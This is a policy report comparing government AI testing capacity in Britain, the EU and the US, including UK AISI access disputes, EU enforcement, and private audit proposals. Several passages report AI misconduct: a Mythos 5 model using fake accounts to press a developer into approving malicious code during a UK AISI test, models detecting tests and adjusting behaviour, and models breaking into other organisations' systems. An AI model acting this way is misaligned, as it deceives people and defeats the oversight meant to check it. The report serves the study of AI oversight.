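Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain, like the United States, founded its testing body after leading companies had promised the White House earlier that year that they would carry out tests. The British government had also begun buying computers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* mentions Isambard-AI, a supercomputer the government had announced that September.

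The institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. The technology secretary, Kyle (2025), wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud.

By mid-2026, UK AISI had £66 million a year, longer-term funding commitments and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority access to publicly funded computers worth over £1.5 billion, which it shares with other researchers. Its budget is about eight times the American centre's, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, and would still be about three times as large if Congress granted the increase the administration requested.

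Funding is only a rough guide to what each body can do. The American centre has completed more than 40 evaluations on its small budget, and American testers do not have to worry that their own government will give a foreign government access before them. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, thinks the British institute has more capacity overall.

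UK AISI has brought skilled people into government despite paying less than private companies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Several of its leaders came from developers. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, who also advises the prime minister on AI, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Company work therefore trained some of the people who now run the government's tests. But a few senior careers are weak evidence about the whole staff, because junior testers may find it harder to turn down a company's higher pay.

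Companies have also contributed money. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI runs, and Microsoft and others added to it, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund now totals more than £27 million. OpenAI's pledge is small compared with the institute's budget and pays for research on making AI systems behave as intended, but it is still awkward for a public tester to run a fund that depends partly on a company whose models it assesses. It is somewhat reassuring that UK AISI has continued to publish unflattering results about OpenAI's models.

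### What the tests found

In its first year, UK AISI reported results on four large language models from major companies and also tested several models before release. It tested in tiers, starting with quick automated tests. If these show a worrying jump in ability, testers spend another week or two trying to find stronger ways to draw out what the model can do. The most serious cases go to full expert red-teaming, sometimes with an experiment that compares people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search.

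Running automated tests first saves expensive experts for the models that seem to need them, but if an automated test underestimates a dangerous model, that model won't get the deeper test. UK AISI said in 2024 that the reliability of this screening was an open scientific question, and warned that the science was too young for an independent evaluator to certify a system as safe.

The institute's cyberattack tests from spring 2026 are a good example of how it uses its money. Besides The Last Ones, UK AISI runs a second simulated attack called Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed. In May the institute reported results for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, writes that this version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also completed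 The Last Ones six times, up from three for the earlier version.

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded at The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the older version, but with so few attempts the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of the nine successes nearly one time in five. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, since no earlier model had completed it. More attempts would show more clearly whether the newer version is better, but the cost of computing limits how many a public tester can run.

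Some of the institute's findings concern how models behave when given a task, which can be harder to interpret than a count of successful attacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during one UK AISI evaluation, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have detected that they were being tested. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that recent models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour.

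A government with no testers could not have had that disagreement, because it would have had only Anthropic's explanation and perhaps a private assessor's opinion of it. But owning a laboratory does not settle every question, since both sides had test results and still interpreted them differently.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, citing its parent department's annual report. This is good evidence that the companies' own tests had missed flaws, or that the companies had not yet fixed the ones they knew about. However, UK AISI can only advise developers to fix the flaws it finds.

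The institute also publishes findings for people without access to unreleased models. According to the *AI Security Institute* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 found that AI systems were outperforming PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helping people without expert training succeed at laboratory work they once could not have done.

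The institute's most widely used product is probably Inspect, a free, open-source program for writing and running evaluations. It handles the parts most tests share, such as giving a model tools, keeping track of a long exchange and grading the answers. Other countries' institutes use it, and so do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. In this case the government helps private testers, because a new assessor can start with public software instead of building its own. An official who has learned Inspect can also more easily rerun a test that an outsider wrote in it.

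Cavanaugh and Camilleri see a British industry of private assessors and research groups, including Apollo Research and the AI company Faculty, forming around UK AISI and the Bletchley summit. They want the institute to help such firms become trusted providers. Public testing then makes private testing cheaper, a form of complementarity that the debate about crowding out tends to overlook. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge the risk that the institute's scarce technical staff would spend so much time supporting the industry that they tested fewer models themselves.

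### Access that others can withdraw

Problems with access began early. At Bletchley Park, companies agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly reported that by May 2024, MPs on the science committee were worried by a Politico report that the institute had been unable to get access to some of these models. In a statement published by Wired-Gov, the committee's chair, Greg Clark, called on the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models. He also wanted ministers to be ready to legislate quickly if existing regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed.

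On June 12, 2026, the US government barred everyone who was not an American national from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the ban covered even allied countries' cyber defenders and foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the directive less than three weeks after issuing it.

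Then, on September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI. The Next Web, summarising the *Financial Times*, describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The 2024 complaints suggest there may have been earlier gaps, so whether this was the first case depends on what counts as a major model. Comparable American organisations did get access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that British officials feared only Washington would end up reviewing frontier AI. The British government pointed out that it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

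On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official explained the request by saying that the developers were "American companies". Two days before the report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says the request covered these models.

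The White House had reversed itself by October 11, when the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again share models with Britain without coming into conflict with the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). At that year's pace of about one release every 15 days, a 17-day gap would on average cover one new model. UK AISI can test a model after launch like any other customer, provided the model is on sale in Britain, but its findings then come too late to affect the decision to release.

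Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI while METR was working inside the company. Anthropic has not explained its decision, but the American government is a more likely cause than crowding out by METR. Anthropic announced that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to the model, and nothing suggests that it preferred METR's testing to Britain's.

The episode weakens any plan that depends on the institute always seeing models before release. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called a British strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Cavanaugh and Camilleri draw the milder conclusion that the institute should do more research for which early access matters less, such as tracing what AI agents have done. That might be sensible, but if it displaced testing before release, a diplomatic dispute would have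 reduced what Britain can learn about a new model in time to influence its developer.

### A law that ministers promised and then put off

Britain once planned to give the institute a basis in law. The Labour government elected in July 2024 agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* says the government promised to consult shortly on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the testing institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers.

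Even this plan may have left the institute without a right to demand models. The stated aim of putting it on a statutory footing was to strengthen its voluntary collaboration with developers. A law can protect a body from being abolished by a minister and still leave it to ask developers for access. H.R. 9363, the American bill to establish CAISSI in law, also wouldn't give it a right to demand models.

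In April 2026, however, when asked about compulsory independent safety assessments, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government wanted to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. Narayan described UK AISI's role as building evidence to inform government, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AI Security Institute took the same position in October, writing in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to work with companies on good technical practice that could later inform formal standards.

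The next month, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praised UK AISI's expertise but found ten gaps in the country's framework. These included the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports, and restrict or stop a model's deployment. The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. If UK AISI thought a model dangerous and its developer thought it safe, the developer could release it, and a bigger budget for the institute would not change that.

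Parliament's dealings with the institute had also been slow. In September, before the report, the committee wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that it had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. The institute then proposed a date when MPs would be away, according to the Business and Trade Committee (2026). A missed meeting proves little, but an institute that relies on companies' agreement to do its work still needs to be accountable to someone other than those companies.

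Pressure for stronger oversight grew at the end of November, when de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, although they were highly uncertain. They also said that present safety methods had "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The next day, Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee, credited Sunak with founding the institute and set out four principles (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). One was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps by working inside the companies. Burnham hopes to reach an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large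 economies.

A week later, on December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models. He warned that a purely British law could cut the country off from technology developed overseas, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The government has been considering smaller legal changes on AI security, as Muncaster reported in October in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026). But more than two years after the promise of binding rules, Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

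### Did the companies' cooperation cost Britain a law?

The British case shows that company testing does not always leave a government without testers of its own. Frightened ministers might have built a bigger institute if companies had not been testing. But companies gave UK AISI access to unreleased models, and some of its leaders gained their expertise at developers, so without the companies' involvement Britain would probably have started with a weaker institute.

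Crowding out is easier to suspect in the lack of a law compelling access. For almost three years, ministers could get most of what they wanted from developers by asking, so politicians, as in the United States, did not have to decide whether to compel access. If they had, some ministers might have chosen to do so.

The timing only modestly supports this account. The government promised a law after the companies had made their commitments, so the commitments did not prevent it from planning one. While the plan stalled, Britain changed its prime minister and Americans elected a president hostile to AI regulation. Either event could have mattered more than the companies' cooperation.

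Ministers have also not said that companies' testing of their own models makes a law unnecessary. Reynolds's reason is Britain's dependence on models built in other countries, which would be just as strong a reason if the companies did no testing. The committee that wants new powers accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could still make testing a condition of selling a model there, but a developer might then decide that the British market was not worth the trouble.

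That danger is real, but Reynolds's caution did not protect Britain's early access in September, when there was no British law for anyone to object to. A law might have helped the companies resist, because a developer legally required to let Britain test its model has better grounds to refuse an informal White House request than one that has only promised to cooperate. But if Washington turned its request into an order, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market, which could leave UK AISI with a legal right to test a model that nobody in Britain was allowed to use.

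An international agreement would reduce this problem, because a company could not escape the rule by avoiding one country. Pursuing one could also give ministers a reason to delay a British law for another year. If the G20 talks fail, ministers will still have a well-funded institute and will still have to decide whether companies can refuse it access.

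## Do other governments build more capacity when the law requires evaluation?

Britain has government testers but no law that makes developers cooperate with them. The European Union started with a law, the AI Act, which requires companies to evaluate their most capable models and lets officials check the results. If voluntary testing makes governments complacent, a government that requires testing by law should have built more testing capacity of its own.

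### What European law requires

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. Schwab and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, although the developer can argue otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when it knows that it is developing such a model. It must also assess and reduce the risks and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, but it may do the evaluation itself.

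A voluntary Code of Practice goes further: companies that sign it must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models and must send the Commission any reports that result, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even in Europe, then, the duty to use outside evaluators applies only to companies that accepted it. By May 2026, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed, but Meta had not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information.

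The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough, or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code. The office can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than €9 billion.

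The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the powers to enforce them a year later. Developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU has since postponed other parts of the Act. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that rules for high-risk uses of AI will apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

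The EU delayed some of its AI rules but kept the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models on schedule. If company testing had persuaded officials that they could wait, these powers would have been the obvious ones to delay. The delayed rules mostly concern how people use AI, and the reported reasons for delaying them were unfinished technical standards and fears about competitiveness.

### The first four months of enforcement

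Before August 2026, officials relied on discussions with developers about their safety practices. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that these discussions will remain the "first tool of choice" and that the formal powers are available when discussion is not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews, says the office did so because the documents the companies had disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. In November, the Commission asked both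 companies for more detail, including how many incidents had happened and what they had changed in response. British and American testers can also ask such questions, but they cannot fine a company for refusing to answer.

However, it is unclear how far the Act applies to models that escaped during a test, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

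Companies also still supply the answers to regulators' questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three policy groups wrote an open letter in November saying that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The groups urged the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) adds that developers make important decisions about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose them as decisions. A regulator that cannot repeat a company's tests may therefore depend on those tests almost as much when the law requires them as when the company promises them voluntarily.

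### Too few people for the job

In June 2026, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit at 36 people in July. Politis reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people combined, and that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to them in 2027. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030.

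The Commission had planned since May 2024 for the whole office to have 140 staff, according to Eunews (2024), so reaching that number took about two years. One difficulty was money, as Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission was not counting on additional funding in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027. The office also had trouble hiring. At one point it still had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, although it had recruited people from Google and UK AISI. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as scientific adviser. Neither account attributes the delays to company testing, though developers do compete for the same specialists.

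The office has bought some of the expertise it lacks. It offered contracts worth €9.08 million in six parts, which *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists:

| Subject | Value (€ million) |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.8 |
| Cyberattacks | 2.0 |
| Loss of control over AI | 1.8 |
| Harmful manipulation | 1.2 |
| Wider social risks, such as discrimination | 1.2 |
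| Software for testing AI agents | 1.08 |

A consortium led by the research group FAR.AI won the first contract. It will give the office descriptions of how people could misuse AI to make such weapons, tests for these risks, and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One member, SecureBio, also works for the American testing centre and licenses its tests to several frontier developers. SecureBio can therefore use its experience with companies to help two governments, though a test that a developer already uses is a weak check on that developer.

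In its July 2026 action plan, the Commission committed to supporting a more permanent EU evaluation capacity in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity. The Commission says that most leading external evaluators are based outside the EU, and calls the work urgent because external evaluation is becoming best practice. This is evidence of complementarity, because officials cite the growth of external testing as a reason to pay for more of it, although they also want Europe to depend less on foreign companies.

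It is not yet clear how much of this new capacity will be public. The Commission will invite proposals to set it up. The new capacity will support the AI Office's work and evaluate models for developers that need to comply with the Act and the code. If a private group runs it and developers become its main customers, it could resemble a subsidised outside assessor more than a government laboratory.

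### What twenty jurisdictions have written down

Schwab and colleagues' mapping allows a wider comparison. In June and July 2026, five researchers searched the laws, official guidance, strategies and bills of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions. They kept 101 documents that dealt with general-purpose AI and recorded each section on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions or incident reporting, using AI to help with much of the extraction. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing on one of these subjects. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

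The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment, in which an organisation checks a system it built or uses. Thirty allow an independent third party to do the assessment, sometimes as an alternative to self-assessment. In a separate count of who must carry out evaluations, thirty provisions assign the duty to a national authority.

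Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's 2025 framework law. The paper's summary says that only the EU binds developers, but its detailed findings include Korea. Korea's computing threshold for the most powerful models is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also meet two other conditions.

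The finding that governments build capacity faster than they impose legal duties rests on these counts, which are weak evidence of how much capacity exists. A promise to expand an institute counts once, whether the government later hires a hundred people or nobody, and the researchers did not record whether the institutes had the staff or money to do their work. The finding is better evidence of what governments are willing to put in writing. Most governments seem to find it easier to set up a testing body than to order a foreign company to submit to its tests.

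Chile, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria have tried to start by making evaluation compulsory, but none of their draft bills has passed. Two experts on Chile told the researchers they did not expect its bill to go further in its present form, and one said academics, businesses and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

### How Canada and Singapore differ

Canada and Singapore both have institutes without legal powers over developers, but their governments have taken different approaches. Canada is trying to do more of its own research and testing. Its 2026 AI strategy promises to expand the institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. One body runs academic research programmes and another does government-directed research. The National Research Council has also advertised for people to evaluate frontier models. Hiring them would fill a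 gap, since there is no published record of Canada running a model in the joint tests that Adan and colleagues studied.

An expert on Canada told Schwab and colleagues that a general AI law was unlikely because the government's priority was turning AI research into business. The expert also said that Canada's voluntary code carried little weight because major frontier developers had not signed it. This does not fit the crowding-out explanation well, since ministers are unlikely to have relied on a code that those companies had not signed. Promises that companies made elsewhere may still have reassured them.

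Singapore has put more effort into helping companies run their own tests. Its AI Verify framework describes how to test AI systems and lists specific technical attacks to try. In 2026 it added a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. These materials give inexperienced companies free guidance, but they are voluntary, and publishing a method does not show whether a company applied it honestly. The government has also promised to test frontier models itself, and has proposed a basic set of required safety tests and, eventually, a system for accrediting testers.

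Japan's government compels some AI testing without a law that requires it. Its 2026 purchasing guideline requires companies that sell generative AI to the government to have it tested before release and again after a major update. An expert on Japan said companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Sorting countries by whether they have a binding law would therefore understate the pressure on companies in Japan.

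### What the institutes share

Governments can reduce the cost of testing by sharing methods. The EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to Christoph, its members are developing shared approaches to evaluating models and documenting the results. Some institutes have run tests together, and some use UK AISI's Inspect software. This probably helps small institutes most, since they can start from methods others have tried.

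But membership does not guarantee access to models, as the White House's September request to hold them back from Britain showed.

Cooperation between governments could also crowd out state capacity, if a smaller country decides its partners are already doing the work. Switzerland may be an example. Schwab and colleagues found only one relevant Swiss document, and their expert reviewer attributed the lack of others to Switzerland relying on the reach of the EU's law.

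### Comparing the countries

The EU has fewer government testers than Britain, the opposite of what we would expect if legal duties led governments to hire them. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, over twice as many people as the AI Office's whole safety unit. The gap is not new. An article in European Business Review, apparently from early 2025, counted about 30 AI Office staff working on the Act, compared with over 150 people at the British institute.

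The comparison does not support the idea that industry-run evaluation crowds out government staff either. Britain and the United States both rely on voluntary access, yet Britain has a large institute and the United States a small one. Reliance on companies does coincide with weak legal powers, since only the EU, of the three, can compel a developer to provide access. But this is nearly true by definition, because a government stops relying on voluntary access by passing a law that requires access.

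The mapping allows a slightly larger test. France and Germany come under the EU's law, so counting them together with the EU leaves eighteen cases. Nine of these have an evaluation body, including both of the cases with a binding duty on developers, the EU and South Korea. This is only weak evidence that law builds capacity, because two cases chosen at random from the eighteen would both have an evaluation body nearly a quarter of the time.

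Wealth may explain more than the law does. Eight of the twelve high-income cases have an evaluation body, compared with one of the six poorer ones, India. Rich governments can afford both testers and the lawyers to draft and enforce AI rules, so laws and institutes would tend to appear together even if neither caused the other. A government worried about AI may also pass laws and set up an institute for that reason. The count may miss some bodies, because it includes only those named in an official document.

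It is also too early to judge the law's effect on staffing. Companies have had legal duties in the EU for 16 months, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them for only four. The 40 or so additional posts planned for 2027 will be a better test. Even if the Commission fills them all, it will be hard to tell whether the law was the reason, because the Commission advertised posts in the same summer that it gained its enforcement powers and models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

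## Can private auditors replace government testers, or do they need them?

The European Commission is hiring testers and paying private groups to do some of the testing. Some American legislators want private bodies to do most of it. Under their proposals, developers would have to hire independent auditors to check their safety claims, and officials would license the auditors or punish companies that did not comply. This could give governments trained people and better evidence, or an excuse not to test models themselves.

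### What an auditor would check

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, makes a detailed case for private auditors. It defines an audit more broadly than a model evaluation. Auditors use non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to compare its systems and practices with relevant standards. They examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the company never releases it. The paper proposes that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

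The paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" because some audits depend more on trusting the company than others. At the first level, which matches the best practice of early 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information and assess risks across the company. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out having been deceived about anything important, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. A determined company could therefore still mislead the auditors a government relied on today.

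The paper argues against relying wholly on governments because they may lack the expertise, staff and speed. The American record offers some support for this. METR was publishing its findings about Anthropic in autumn 2026, while the government's testing centre was still under instructions not to publish. Britain's record offers less, since UK AISI has kept up with new models when it could get access to them.

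However, the paper proposes supervision by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be obvious candidates to do the auditing. That is a reason for some caution about their preference for private auditors, though few people have more experience of such audits.

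### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later. The law covers developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

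Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must also publish a "high-level summary" of the audit within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A developer would find it hard to avoid these duties by leaving the state, because Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, according to lawmakers' estimates reported by Dougherty (2026).

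The main weakness of private audits is that they check only whether a company follows its own safety framework. The median framework scored 18 percent in SaferAI's study, so a company could pass its audit by meeting weak commitments. The chemical industry's auditors had the same problem. Still, an audit could catch a company that ignored its framework.

A yearly audit can also go out of date quickly. At 2026's pace of about one major release every 15 days, five leading developers would each release about five models between audits.

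The law leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general and gives no role to a public testing body. An attorney general could sue a company based on a critical audit, but would need technical help to recognise that a favourable one had missed something. Even a law this limited was hard to pass elsewhere. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced. Illinois also faced fierce lobbying, though not from Anthropic or OpenAI.

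### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill in June 2026 that relies on "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the government would license to assess developers. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, written by a member of the advocacy group Fathom, says that Fathom's staff developed the idea a decade ago. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes the draft as a dramatic expansion of the Illinois idea. Some in the industry objected to the bill's "aggressive auditing regime", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

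Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill in July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would base a developer's duties on its size over the previous three years. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI, would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much as in Illinois. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions are good enough.

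Under the bill, "good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A verifier can estimate the chance of such an incident, but weighing it against the benefits is partly a political judgement. Officials would write minimum requirements for the assessments, which could settle some of that judgement, but a private body would still make the first decision about a particular model.

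The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't soften the report first. The company would have 14 days to say how it would fix any problems, and the verifier another seven to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90.

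Supporters think this would keep up with the technology better than detailed rules. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far because it doesn't write technical standards into law. Fathom likes that verifiers would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences for poor work. But competition could also lower standards if developers prefer the least demanding verifier.

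The bill has made little visible progress. In August, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a September committee session to amend it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he wanted new language on containing models after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Committee approval might not have helped much. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. If the bill doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

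### Who would judge the verifiers?

The June draft would have written the government's testing centre into law, had it certify the verifiers and sent it their audits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The July bill instead gives supervision of the verifiers to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The bill doesn't mention the centre, provide money for testing or require the government to test models routinely.

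It comes closest in the rules for suspending a model. The commerce secretary must prepare a technical assessment before making the finding needed for a final order, but only if the secretary has published methods for such assessments.

Yet the under secretary could hardly do the job without testers. To license a verifier, the under secretary must find every element of its plan adequate, including its benchmarks and methods. The under secretary must also revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete, or if the verifier approved models that turn out to be too dangerous and gave no proper warning. If a verifier wrongly reports that a model can't help anyone make a virus, officials with their own testers might discover the error in a laboratory. Without testers, they would probably learn of it from a rival assessor, an honest company or a disaster. The bill allows panels of outside experts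 to advise on licences, but they would help more with reviewing plans than with checking results.

A shortage of public staff could even stop the system from starting. Very large developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one with room for a client. If the under secretary's office were too small to process applications, they would never have to hire one, and only the weaker yearly audits would start. The bill would also bar states from imposing their own audit requirements, which would probably end the one in Illinois.

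The sponsors may have left out the testing centre because H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law, already covered it. The two bills would make more sense together than separately, but Congress would have to pass both and then provide the money.

### Would auditors train public testers or take them?

Private evaluators already help governments. SecureBio works for the American testing centre, and FAR.AI leads a group supplying tests to the EU. A legal duty to hire verifiers would create steady demand for evaluators and encourage more people to learn the work. A government could later hire some of them and learn from years of reports. The objection is that verifiers would have to recruit their first staff from the people governments also need.

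Rough staffing numbers suggest that the objection is right in the short term. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes employ only a few hundred people full time on safety evaluation. If that means 300, UK AISI alone employs about a third of them. Suppose each of five very large developers needed a team of 25 verifiers, or 125 people in all. METR used two and a half people to study one question at one company, so 25 is not excessive for a continuous review of everything. If existing non-profits could spare half of the 125, the other 60 or so would have to come from developers, governments or new training. UK AISI's entire technical staff is less than twice that number.

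Pay would make it hard for governments to keep their share of specialists. Under the American centre's budget request, most specialists would earn no more than $169,279. If verifiers paid double that, a team of 25 would cost about $8.5 million a year. The smallest company that counted as very large would spend an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the team would cost about a quarter of 1 percent of that. The company could easily afford this, but a public laboratory would need the legislature's approval to match those salaries.

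But at $169,279 each, all 125 people would cost a government only about $21 million a year, less than the $27 million the administration requested for the whole testing centre in 2027. For the United States, then, hiring these people is harder than paying them, and it would be harder still if a new law made private firms compete for them at the same time.

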